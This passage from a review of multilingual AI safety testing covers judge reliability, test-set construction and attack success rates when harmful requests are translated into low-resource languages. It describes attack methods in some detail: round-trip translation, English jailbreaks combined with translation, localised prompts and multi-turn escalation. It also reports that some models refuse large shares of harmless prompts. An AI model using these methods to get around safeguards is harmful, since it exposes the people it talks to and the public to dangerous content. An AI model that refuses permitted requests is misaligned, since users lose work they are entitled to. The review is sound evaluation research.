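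Answers that only translate the request contain no refusal phrase, so the word list counts them as successes. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, the judge treats an answer with nothing specific or relevant as a refusal, so it gives them zero. The classifier evidently accepted many of them. It marked 40 of Vicuna's 50 answers as successes, but only 19 of the answers the researchers read were not translations. If it scored the same 50 answers, as the paper's description implies, at least 21 of its 40 successes were just translated requests. Alarming words in the request may have been enough to raise the score.

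The comparison shows that the word list greatly overstated this attack's success, at least on Vicuna, if success means a harmful answer. It doesn't show that 2.7% is the right figure, because nobody independently labelled the answers to check how many harmful ones the language model missed or how many harmless ones it counted as harmful. The language model may also have given low scores to useful answers that the translation software had garbled. The judges also didn't always score the same text. The word list counted an attack as successful if any of the four answers lacked a refusal phrase, the classifier scored one preselected answer, and the language model scored all four and kept the highest score.

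The low figure is also weak evidence about stronger models. Llama 2 and Vicuna are 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 that probably understood very little Zulu. GPT-4 had engaged with 53% of the Zulu requests in Yong and colleagues' test.

### How far judges agree with native speakers

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers on which two judges give the same label, but it can look impressive when nearly all answers are safe. Suppose a model judge and a person each call 95% of answers safe. They would agree on 90.5% by chance alone (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

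κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 92% of answers, kappa is only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Model judges agree with human labels more closely on whether an answer is a refusal than on whether it is harmful. Zhou and colleagues compared two model judges with human labels on 185 answers. Kappa was 0.92 and 0.95 for refusal, and 0.78 and 0.76 for harmful content. Most of the errors on harmful content were harmless answers that the judges called harmful. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of jailbreaks in Indian languages, found that a model judge agreed with native speakers more often when choosing between safe and unsafe than when giving graded scores.

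The best evidence on low-resource languages comes from Akinode and colleagues, who compared three model judges with the majority verdict of three native speakers. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge labelled the same way as the majority.

| Judge | Swahili | Hausa | Chichewa | Yorùbá | Igbo | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 57.0 |
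| Gemini 3.5 | 75.3 | 75.7 | 71.2 | 67.3 | 64.7 | 62.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 67.6 | 69.0 | 67.1 | 60.1 |

A judge that labels four answers in ten differently from native speakers is a poor basis for a success rate, even though having three labels rather than two made agreement harder. The newer judges narrowed the gap between languages, partly by doing better in Igbo and Amharic but also by doing worse in Swahili.

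*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested whether models would write misinformation. Its three judges usually matched human annotators on more than 85% of answers, but here too accuracy was lower in Igbo, and it varied more between judges. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o with bilingual annotators on 3,000 answers in South Asian languages and found an average kappa of 0.63.

The amount of data in a language does not fully predict how well judges do. In the joint test, the model judge and human annotators disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of answers), followed by Telugu (15.0%). *M-GATE* (2026) found almost no difference between high- and low-resource languages, with correlations between model and human scores of 0.77 to 0.80 in all three of its tiers. But M-GATE grades language quality rather than safety, and it compares the average of three models with the average of three people, which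 smooths out individual errors. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports over 92% agreement with people on safety verdicts, but this is an average over ten languages and could hide low agreement in one of them.

Other studies test whether judges are consistent across languages, which requires no native speakers. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges correct answers to the same questions in 25 languages, so the verdicts should have matched. Consistency averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured agreement among their six judges on answers to violent and criminal requests. Chance-corrected agreement on whether an answer was safe fell from 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. Raw agreement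 barely changed, from 92% in English to 90% in Telugu, so reporting it alone would have hidden the decline. Agreement on whether the answer was a refusal stayed near 0.9 in every language.

A judge can also be consistently wrong. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one judge was most consistent across languages on a dataset where it was right only 56% of the time. On another dataset, it was right 74% of the time but much less consistent. Only a comparison with people or with known correct answers can detect this error, and researchers often omit it where they need it most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges on various tasks. Eight made no such comparison, including three that judged low-resource languages, and some of the others checked the judge only in English.

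### How a judge's errors create or hide a gap

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 answers in English and 1,000 in Yorùbá, and the judge is good in English but poor in Yorùbá. The invented figures below show two ways this can go wrong.

| | Truly harmful | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 90 (90%) | 18 (2%) | 10.8% |
| Yorùbá, judge flags too much | 100 | 70 (70%) | 135 (15%) | 20.5% |
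| Yorùbá, judge misses too much | 300 | 105 (35%) | 7 (1%) | 11.2% |

In the second row, the model is as safe in Yorùbá as in English but appears almost twice as easy to attack in Yorùbá. In the third row, it is three times as easy to attack in Yorùbá, but the measured rates for the two languages are nearly the same.

If native speakers label a sample, the tester can correct the measured rate for these errors. For the second row, this gives (0.205 − 0.15) / (0.70 − 0.15), or 10%. But the correction needs a large sample. If speakers check 100 harmless answers and find that the judge flagged 15, the 95% confidence interval for that error rate runs from about 9% to 23%. At the low end of that interval, the corrected attack success rate is about 18%, and at the high end it is below zero.

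A judge's errors distort a comparison less when they are similar in both conditions. When Zhou and colleagues changed judges, the overall attack success rate rose from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the measured effect of putting the harmful part of a request into Chinese fell only from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. A tester comparing Igbo with English cannot assume that the errors are similar, because judges are much less reliable in Igbo.

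Judges may also be least accurate where attacks succeed most often. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested twelve models in English and had a person recheck about 80 answers from each. Agreement between the judge and the person (kappa) was 0.91 for the model with the lowest attack success rate and 0.71 for the one with the highest. If the same pattern holds across languages, the highest attack success rates are also the least certain.

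Akinode and colleagues' results appear to include a real case of a hidden gap. On their largest set of prompts, GPT-4.1 judged that attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 9.6% of the time in Hausa and 10.8% in Swahili. Native speakers labelled answers to a sample of 50 prompts and put the rates at 34% and 16%. The sample may have been harder than the full set, and the paper doesn't give the judge's own rates for those 50 prompts. But the judge and the native speakers disagreed on a quarter of GPT-5.2's Hausa answers in the sample. That is enough to explain the Hausa difference if nearly all of the judge's errors were harmful answers that it missed.

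## How test sets in other languages are made

The prompts can also create or hide a gap between languages. If a tester's Swahili prompts are clumsier than the English ones, or ask for milder things, the success rates will differ even if every response is judged correctly. Most test sets start from English prompts translated by machine or by hand. Some teams collect prompts from places where people speak the language, and a recent method fills translated templates with local people, groups and events.

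### Translating English prompts

Machine translation is the cheapest method. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) used Google Translate on 385 harmful requests from AdvBench to build a test in 18 languages, from Spanish to Guaraní. Because the requests are the same in every language, testers can compare results for each request across languages.

Machine translation also imitates an attacker who knows no Zulu and uses a translation website. Translation errors are part of that attack, so the tester should leave them in. If the aim is to learn how a model treats Zulu speakers, the errors are a defect, because Zulu speakers would word the request differently.

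A translated test set keeps the faults of the English original. AdvBench's many near-identical requests for bomb-making instructions, for example, reappear in every language. Translation also misses harms that English speakers would not think of. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fraud around *jeonse*, a Korean system in which a tenant gives the landlord a large lump-sum deposit. Translating a generic English prompt about scams would not produce a test for this kind of fraud.

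Human translators make fewer errors than machine translation but cost more. Native speakers checked the prompts in MultiJail, a ten-language set built by Deng and colleagues. It covers 18 categories of risk, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026). For the CompositeHarm set in *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) lowered the cost by having a translation model produce drafts in five Indian languages, which students fluent in each language then corrected. The students also checked that any trick in the wording had survived, because tidying up an oddly phrased jailbreak may remove what made it work.

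Even a perfect translation of an English prompt reflects an English speaker's concerns. *IndicSafe* instead uses prompts about South Asian social and political harms, which native speakers translated into 12 languages.

### How a bad translation changes the rate

Translation errors can raise or lower the measured attack success rate. Suppose a tester uses software to translate a request for a forged doctor's note into Swahili, and it renders "forge" as "get". If the model responds by explaining how to book an appointment, a test that counts every non-refusal as a success will report a higher rate. The error probably lowers the rate if only harmful content counts, because the model never received the harmful request. A bad translation can also produce a real success when the wording is strange enough to avoid a refusal but clear enough for the model to infer what the user wants.

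Ifebi and colleagues tested the effect of poor translation by translating each prompt into the target language, back into English and then into the target language again. Compared with a single translation, this raised the attack success rate from 14% to 51% in Korean for one small model, Aya Expanse, and from 15% to 48% in Hindi for another, Llama 3.1. They suggest that the new phrasing weakens the model's detection of harm. But they counted any coherent answer that a classifier did not label a refusal as a success, so harmless answers to prompts that had lost their harmful meaning would count too. Whatever the cause, both increases exceed 30 percentage points, which is more than many of the differences that researchers report between languages.

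### Checking a translation

A common way to check a translated prompt is to translate it back into English and compare it with the original. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) did this for prompts in Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa, using three automatic scores with a threshold for each. One of the scores, METEOR, matches words between the two texts, including synonyms and words with different endings, and takes word order into account.

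These scores measure matching words rather than meaning. If "forge" comes back as "get" in a twenty-word sentence, the other nineteen words still match and the score stays high, although the request is no longer harmful. The software may also reverse its own mistake when it translates back into English, so a bad Zulu prompt can produce good English. A low score may come from an error in the back-translation, even when the prompt itself is good.

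Another check compares two independent translations into the same language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) did this for a test of Llama 3.1 in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. It kept only prompts whose two translations scored above 0.3 on chrF, which measures how many short runs of letters two texts share. The filter changed the attack success rate in each language by at most 2.4 percentage points. That is mildly reassuring, since the unfiltered rates were 7% to 11% in these languages and zero in English. But two translation programs trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

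Only someone who reads the language can tell whether a translated prompt sounds natural and still asks for something harmful. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used a language model to translate prompts into five Indian languages, and had native speakers check a small sample in each for accuracy, fluency, cultural relevance and harmful intent. Small samples can miss many errors. If a speaker reads 20 prompts and finds no errors, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate still extends to 16%.

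### Prompts from local sources

Prompts written by native speakers use local slang and refer to local institutions and grievances that a translator would have no reason to add. According to Choi and colleagues, the Aya Red-teaming dataset contains such prompts in eight languages, with each harm labelled as global or local. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench, a test set for Singapore. They took harmful text from the web, used a language model to extend it, and translated it with a method designed to preserve its toxicity. The set covers Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. It tests safety filters rather than chat models.

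Local prompts make it harder to compare results across languages. If attacks succeed more often in Korean than in Hindi, the reason may be that the Korean requests were milder or better disguised. LinguaSafe, which Lemofouet and colleagues describe in their review, combines translated, freely adapted and native prompts in 12 languages. This lets a tester check whether a gap between two languages also appears on the translated prompts.

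XL-SafetyBench covers ten countries with one language each: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India (in Hindi), Indonesia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. For each country, the set has 25 types of harm that all ten share, such as phishing, and 25 that are specific to the country, such as *jeonse* fraud in South Korea. Language models wrote the requests, and two native speakers per country picked three for each type. An attacking model then reworded every request until it got past each of three other models, which gave 450 jailbreak prompts per country.

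This last step makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, because the set keeps only attacks that have already worked. Ten general-purpose models had an average success rate of 44.8% on these prompts, but individual models ranged from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. The average was lowest for the United States (34.5%) and highest for the UAE (57.0%). Choi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the language or the country-specific requests caused such differences. They propose testing countries that share a language, such as Spain and Mexico.

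### Refusing or failing to understand

Choi and colleagues also wanted to know why an attack had failed. They use GPT-5.2 to check whether each answer complied with the request, whether it contained harmful content, whether that content was specific to the country, and whether the answer was relevant. An attack counts as a success if the answer complies at all, even with partial or indirect guidance. A failed attack counts as a proper refusal if the answer is relevant, and as "neutral-safe" if it is irrelevant or incoherent. The shares of successes, proper refusals and neutral-safe answers add up to 100%.

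The general-purpose models almost never gave neutral-safe answers. Among the 27 models built for particular countries, however, those with lower attack success rates tended to give more neutral-safe answers (a correlation of −0.81). Part of this correlation is automatic, because a neutral-safe answer cannot also count as a successful attack. Better evidence is that four of the seven country-specific models with success rates below 35% gave irrelevant or incoherent answers more often than proper refusals. Two of the models with the lowest attack success rates also scored close to chance on a general knowledge test.

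The method catches a model that rambles, but it could miss one that answers "I can't help with that" to anything it does not understand. Harmless prompts can expose this problem, because a model that refuses only harmful requests should answer them. Akinode and colleagues included such prompts in the seven-language African test described above. Models did not refuse them clearly more often in African languages than in English, but they did give more off-target answers, which suggests poor comprehension. The paper recommends reporting the share of off-target answers next to the attack success rate. GPT-5.2 is also an imperfect judge. It agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of answers (a kappa of 0.66) in the seven countries where Choi and colleagues checked it.

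### MSafeTemp: one template, several versions

A translated test set keeps the requests the same across languages but misses local harms, while a set written natively in each language covers local harms but has requests that differ between languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used templates to try to get both benefits. Their dataset, MSafeTemp, appeared in October 2026 and has two parts. One is for training models, and the other expands 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages.

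First, a language model (Google's Gemma 4) finds the few words that make a request harmful and replaces them with labelled slots. For example, one HarmBench request is for a message urging students to join in bullying a classmate. The template has slots for the group, the activity and the victim, and keeps the rest of the sentence. A different model then checks that the template makes sense and is faithful to the original.

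Gemma then translates the text around the slots. Many language models refuse to translate harmful requests, but the template no longer contains anything to refuse. The second model checks the result, and Gemma repairs only the passages that fail, in up to three rounds. Gemma also writes two paraphrases, so each request has three templates in each language. The checks rejected 24 of 12,000 templates.

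Gemma then fills the slots in three ways:

- Generic harmful versions use words that could appear in any country. In German, the bullying request became a call for football fans to harass a referee. Each template gets up to five of these, or 15 per request and language.
- Localised versions use names from a "cultural card", a list of groups, organisations, events and sensitive topics for each language. The German one asked a real far-right movement to harass naturalised citizens. Gemma may also reword the sentence around the name.
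- Harmless versions keep the form of the request but fill the slots with something innocent. They measure over-refusal.

The localised set has 9,463 prompts, far fewer than the others, because a judge found a suitable local name for only 27% of templates. English and Zulu have no localised version.

The models used for checking also made mistakes. An early judge model would describe a prompt as harmful in its reasoning and then return the opposite verdict, so Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the overall verdict with separate yes-or-no questions and combined the answers in code. They also dropped an automatic grammar check after an audit found that it was usually wrong when it flagged an error in German.

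### What MSafeTemp found in eight open models

Neuwinger and colleagues tested the prompts on eight models with downloadable weights and used GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a safety model from OpenAI, to judge the answers. The figures are percentages of answers, so testing more versions of a request does not by itself raise them. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last is the share of harmless prompts the model refused.

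| Model | English originals | English templates | Translated | Localised | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
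| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |

Olmo is the clearest case of a weakness that English testing would miss. None of the 200 original requests succeeded in English (the true rate could be as high as about 1.9%), but 13.7% of the translated ones did. The English templates had a success rate of only 0.2%, so the increase came from the translation rather than the templates.

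Llama 3.3's attack success rate moved in the opposite direction, falling from 13.0% on the English originals to 5.3% after translation. The rate was already down to 8.0% on the English templates, so 5.0 points of the 7.7-point drop occurred before translation. The rate on the English originals is also imprecise because there are few of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5% to 18.0%. The English templates are the fairer baseline, and translation lowered Llama's rate by 2.7 points relative to them.

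Llama's average also combines very different rates for individual languages. Translated attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time in Dutch but 16.0% in Yoruba and 14.5% in Japanese, both higher than in English. For Olmo, the rate was 2.4% in French but 25.8% in Albanian.

Whether a model's rate rises or falls can also depend on which requests a tester starts from. Neuwinger and colleagues repeated the test in 44 languages with 500 prompts from another English set, WildGuardMix, most of which use jailbreak wording. Olmo's rate rose again (from 2.8% to 10.7%) and Llama's fell again (from 6.7% to 5.6%). Gemma's rate, which had fallen on the HarmBench requests, rose from 0.8% to 3.2%.

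A model with a low attack success rate in the table may also refuse many harmless prompts. GPT-OSS almost never gave a harmful answer but refused nearly a third of the harmless prompts. Qwen3.5 was about as hard to attack and refused only 3.5% of them.

### Does local content matter?

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* argues that success rates on machine-translated prompts are a lower bound, because safety filters get worse when prompts are fully adapted to African settings. MSafeTemp's results do not support this as a general rule for models, since localised prompts succeeded less often than translated ones against seven of the eight models. However, the two sets of prompts differ in other ways. The localised set includes only requests that could take a local name, and Gemma had often reworded them.

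To isolate the effect of the names, Neuwinger and colleagues ran a further test on two models in twelve languages, using the same requests and template wording. Replacing generic words with local names changed the success rate only slightly, from 11.2% to 13.1% for Apertus 8B and from 14.0% to 13.3% for Olmo.

Neuwinger and colleagues argue that local names still matter because they change which requests succeed. Of the requests that worked with either local names or generic fillings, fewer than half worked with both. Of those that worked with only one, about 45% worked only with local names. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because chance would produce a roughly even split if local names were no different from any other words. Models are also sensitive to the exact filling even when all the fillings are generic. Comparing two sets of generic fillings would show how much disagreement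 to expect without local names.

Single cases are more suggestive. A smaller Olmo model refused all five generic German versions of the bullying request but wrote the message for the far-right movement when given the localised version. However, Gemma had also changed wording other than the names in that version, and the harm it asked for was arguably worse. MSafeTemp does not record such changes in severity because it gives every version the harm label of its English original.

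### How people rated the prompts

Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety specialists who were native or fluent speakers to rate a sample of the prompts. They received 15 sets of ratings in 11 languages, or 600 judgments in total. The raters gave the prompts an average of 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They confirmed 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful to them. Some of the refusals in the last column of the table above may therefore have been reasonable.

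These ratings are little evidence of translation quality in the languages where translation is hardest. Ten of the 11 rated languages are European and the other is Chinese, so nobody checked the prompts in Yoruba, Hausa or Bengali. Seven languages had only one rater. Even among the European languages, the naturalness rating was only 3.64 in French and 3.38 in Greek. When two people rated the same Ukrainian prompts, their verdicts on the label matched only 67.5% of the time.

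The raters saw only prompts, so their ratings don't test GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the model that judged the answers. To check it, Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models re-judge a sample of answers from versions of Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1. Each agreed with fewer than half of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's 1,134 harmful verdicts, mainly because GPT-OSS-Safeguard also counts partial answers and information with legitimate uses as harmful. A different judge would probably have produced lower rates throughout the table. Changing the judge usually didn't change whether English or translated prompts had the higher rate, so these comparisons are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

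### Test sets for injected instructions

Anyone building a prompt injection test has to choose the language of the user's task, the planted instruction and everything else the model reads. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) introduces XIH-Bench, which pairs a higher-ranked instruction with a competing lower-ranked one and sets the language of each separately while keeping the task the same. It also runs each task without the lower-ranked instruction, as a baseline in the same language.

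*MAPS* (2025) covers agents, and 400 of its 805 tasks test security. It translates the instructions but leaves the documents, code and tools mainly in English, on the grounds that this is how people who work in other languages use agents today. The evidence and correct answers are therefore the same in every language, but the set does not test what an agent does with a web page written in another language, such as the Portuguese guesthouse review.

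The table compares the main test sets. The row for MSafeTemp describes only the part built from HarmBench.

| Test set | Languages | Size | Origin of prompts | Judge | What is scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmful requests* | | | | | |
| MultiJail | 10 | 315 prompts per language | English prompts, translated and checked by native speakers | GPT-4 | Unsafe, safe and invalid answers |
| Minionese | 18 | 55,440 prompts, half of them harmless | AdvBench, through Google Translate | WildGuard classifier, after back-translation | Answers that are not refusals |
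| CompositeHarm | 6 | 280 prompts per language | Two English sets, machine-translated and corrected by students | Llama 3.3 70B | Harmful answers and refusals |
| *IndicSafe* | 12 | 6,000 prompts | South Asian topics, translated by native speakers | GPT-4o | Whether the answer is safe |
| XL-SafetyBench | 10 | 450 jailbreak prompts per country | Written by language models for each country, selected by native speakers | GPT-5.2 | Compliance, proper refusals, and irrelevant or incoherent answers |
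| MSafeTemp | 60 | 216,486 prompts from 200 requests | HarmBench templates, translated and refilled | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Harmful answers, and refusals of harmless prompts |
| *Injected instructions* | | | | | |
| XIH-Bench | 6 | 78,894 test cases | Pairs of conflicting instructions in varied languages | Comparison with the same task without a conflict | Whether the model follows the higher-ranked instruction |
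| MAPS | 12 | 805 tasks per language, 400 on security | English agent tests with translated instructions | Same correct answers in every language | Task performance and security |

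## Harmful requests translated from English: rates in general-purpose models

Two teams ran the first large tests of translated harmful requests in 2023. Other researchers have since tried some of the same requests on newer models, so readers can check whether translation alone still gets harmful answers.

### GPT-4 and ChatGPT in 2023

Yong and colleagues sent each of their 520 requests to GPT-4 once in English and once in each of twelve other languages, using Google Translate for the translations. The twelve include the four low-resource languages discussed earlier. The last column of the table gives the any-language rate for each group of four languages.

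| Group | Success rate in each language | Any language in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Zulu 53.1%, Scots Gaelic 43.1%, Hmong 28.9%, Guaraní 16.0% | 79.0% |
| Medium-resource | Bengali 13.3%, Thai 10.4%, Hebrew 7.1%, Ukrainian 2.3% | 21.9% |
| High-resource | Hindi 6.5%, Arabic 3.7%, Mandarin 2.7%, Italian 0.6% | 11.0% |
| English | 1.0% | |

GPT-4 refused more than 80% of the requests in every medium- and high-resource language, but only 17% in Zulu. Translation into Zulu alone worked almost as well as a popular English jailbreak, which succeeded with 55.8% of the same requests. Yong and colleagues also compare the jailbreak with the 79% rate at which at least one of four translations succeeded. That comparison is less fair because translation gets four attempts and the jailbreak gets one.

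The harmful answers in low-resource languages were often coherent and on topic, but less detailed than those the jailbreak produced in English. Some of the failures were misunderstandings. When asked for a script that could hack a computer, GPT-4 sometimes answered as if "script" meant a play.

Deng and colleagues first tested ChatGPT with 15 requests in 30 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages: more than 1% for high-resource, 0.1% to 1% for medium and less than 0.1% for low. On average, ChatGPT gave harmful answers about 11% of the time in high-resource languages and 55% of the time in low-resource ones. The requests came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and were unusually effective at getting past refusals.

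MultiJail adds to the 15 requests from the trial 300 more from a dataset, published by Anthropic, of deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. Native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages. GPT-4 judged the answers after they were translated back into English. In the trial, its judgments had agreed closely with human labels (a kappa of 0.86). The table gives percentages of all answers.

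| Language | Group | ChatGPT: harmful | ChatGPT: unusable | GPT-4: harmful | GPT-4: unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Chinese | High | 2.2 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Italian | High | 2.9 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Vietnamese | High | 7.9 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | Medium | 6.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Korean | Medium | 9.8 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Thai | Medium | 18.1 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
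| Bengali | Low | 28.3 | 8.3 | 12.7 | 4.1 |
| Swahili | Low | 7.9 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Javanese | Low | 8.6 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 13.3 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the risk rises as the amount of text in a language falls. ChatGPT's average rises from 4.3% for high-resource languages to 11.3% for medium-resource and 14.9% for low-resource ones, but the second increase depends entirely on Bengali. Without Bengali, the low-resource average would be 8.3%, below the medium-resource average. The pattern holds up better for GPT-4, whose low-resource average without Bengali would be 8.9%, about twice its medium-resource average of 4.1%.

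An attacker who tried each request in all three low-resource languages would have got a harmful answer from ChatGPT for 35.2% of requests and from GPT-4 for 22.9%. Translation quality made little difference. When Deng and colleagues replaced the native speakers' translations with Google's, ChatGPT's average rate rose from 10.2% to 11.2%.

Both teams tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They used different requests, translators and judges, but got similar results for the languages they shared. In English, both rates were about 1%. In Arabic they were 3.5% and 3.7%, and in Bengali 12.7% and 13.3%. Only Thai differed by more than two percentage points (5.1% in MultiJail and 10.4% in the other test). The differences between languages therefore probably come from GPT-4 itself rather than from one team's prompts or judge.

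Even in 2023, not every model gave harmful answers more often in other languages than in English. Deng and colleagues also tested Vicuna, an open model with no safety training of its own. It gave harmful answers to 57.1% of requests in English and to an average of 37.3% in the other languages, where nearly a third of its answers were unusable. Vicuna refused few requests even in English, the language it knew best, so translating requests did more to make its answers unusable than to avoid refusals.

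### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues, cited above for finding that many models are weakest in English, ran the fullest repeat of MultiJail. They used all 315 requests in all ten languages and collected ten answers to each from every configuration. GPT-5.2 judged the answers and matched two human evaluators on 93% to 97% of a sample. The table shows each model family's lowest and highest overall rates, which include English.

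| Family | Attack success rate across configurations |
|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% |

On the same requests in 2023, the average over all ten languages was 5.5% for GPT-4 and 9.2% for ChatGPT. The newer GPT models therefore have rates similar to GPT-4's, though the models at both ends of their range are small (GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini) and the judge was different. Newer models were not always safer. At the same randomness setting, the rate was 4.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.3% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

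Marx and Dunaiski report the opposite trend in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*. They put MultiJail requests in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa to seven commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 mini. Nearly all the attack success rates were below 10%. The two exceptions were DeepSeek-V3's rates of 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

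With translation alone, GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT) gave harmful answers to 7.94% of Swahili requests in Deng and colleagues' 2023 tests, as in the table above. In a second test, they added an English jailbreak to every translated request, and the Swahili rate was 83.49%. The same jailbreak succeeded 72.06% of the time when the requests were in English too. Marx and Dunaiski cite the 83.49% figure when they infer that simple translation has lost most of its effectiveness since 2023. But a rate under 10% in 2026 is not a clear improvement on 7.94%, and DeepSeek's is higher. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested another set of requests in the same ten languages and also found that translation alone gave low harmfulness scores, while adding the jailbreak made the attack much more effective.

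Marx and Dunaiski also found no statistically significant link between language and harmful answers, either within any single model or across all models together (*p* = 0.089). Language did affect how often the models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers. The test was too small to rule out an effect on harm, since only 47 requests passed the back-translation check. At ChatGPT's 2023 rates, 47 requests would produce no successes in English and about four in Swahili, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 12% of the time. English also had the lowest rate of harmful answers for every model, which is weak evidence of a real but small effect.

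*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which used native-speaker judges, found larger differences. Attack success rates for most models were higher in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin than in English. GPT-4o mini had the largest gap, 23 percentage points between Yoruba and English. Most models understood Yoruba poorly, which held down attack success rates without making the models safer. Aya 101, an open model trained on many African languages, had the highest rate of any model in English (60%) but was among the worst at understanding Yoruba.

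The two African studies therefore disagree about GPT-4o mini, whose attack success rate stayed under 10% in all of Marx and Dunaiski's languages. The studies used different languages and requests. Marx and Dunaiski's filter may also have contributed to the difference, since sentences that stay almost unchanged when translated into Zulu and back are likely to be short and plain, which makes them easier for a model to read and recognise as harmful.

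### Longer conversations

Marx and Dunaiski got far higher attack success rates when they spread a request over several messages. They started from a public collection of 537 English conversations in which people had led a model step by step to a harmful answer. They translated the user's messages with Google Translate, kept the 55 conversations with the best translations, and sent the messages to each model one at a time. The messages stayed the same regardless of how the model replied.

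In a second experiment, native speakers corrected the opening message and then carried on the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's replies for up to ten messages.

| Language | Fixed script: range over seven models | Fixed script: average | Human testers: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7–83.6% | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 60.0–78.2% | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 41.8–70.9% | 62.3% | 63.3% |
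| Zulu | 21.8–58.2% | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Xhosa | 21.8–58.2% | 45.7% | 58.0% |

With the fixed script, attacks succeeded most often in English on average, and here the effect of language was statistically significant. This is partly because every conversation in the collection had already worked in English. The models also gave more irrelevant and garbled answers in Zulu and Xhosa.

Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower rates in Zulu and Xhosa to poor translation rather than better safeguards. As evidence, they note that success rates correlated strongly with translation quality (up to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and that the human testers succeeded more often than the fixed script.

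Google's Swahili and Zulu translations had similar average scores on BLEU, a measure of matching word sequences (0.52 and 0.50). Yet attacks succeeded 13 percentage points more often in Swahili conversations than in Zulu ones. The models' weaker grasp of Zulu could explain that gap just as well as the translations could.

The human testers' advantage is also a poor measure of translation quality, because they gained 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate, and less than that in Zulu and Xhosa. Most of the improvement may have come from adapting to the model's replies. The testers worked with only three models, excluding Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was the hardest to attack, whereas the fixed-script averages include all seven. The results also depended heavily on the tester. The three Zulu speakers' success rates ranged from 29% to 79%, and Swahili had only one tester.

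For single messages, there is better evidence that translation quality plays a small part. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much harder or easier each MultiJail request was to refuse in a given language than expected from its English version and the model's general behaviour. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation, although a few severe mistranslations, confirmed by native speakers, did produce extreme results. But native speakers translated the MultiJail requests, so this finding is weak evidence about machine translation into Xhosa over a whole conversation, where one garbled message can affect every later reply.

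### The safety institutes' joint test

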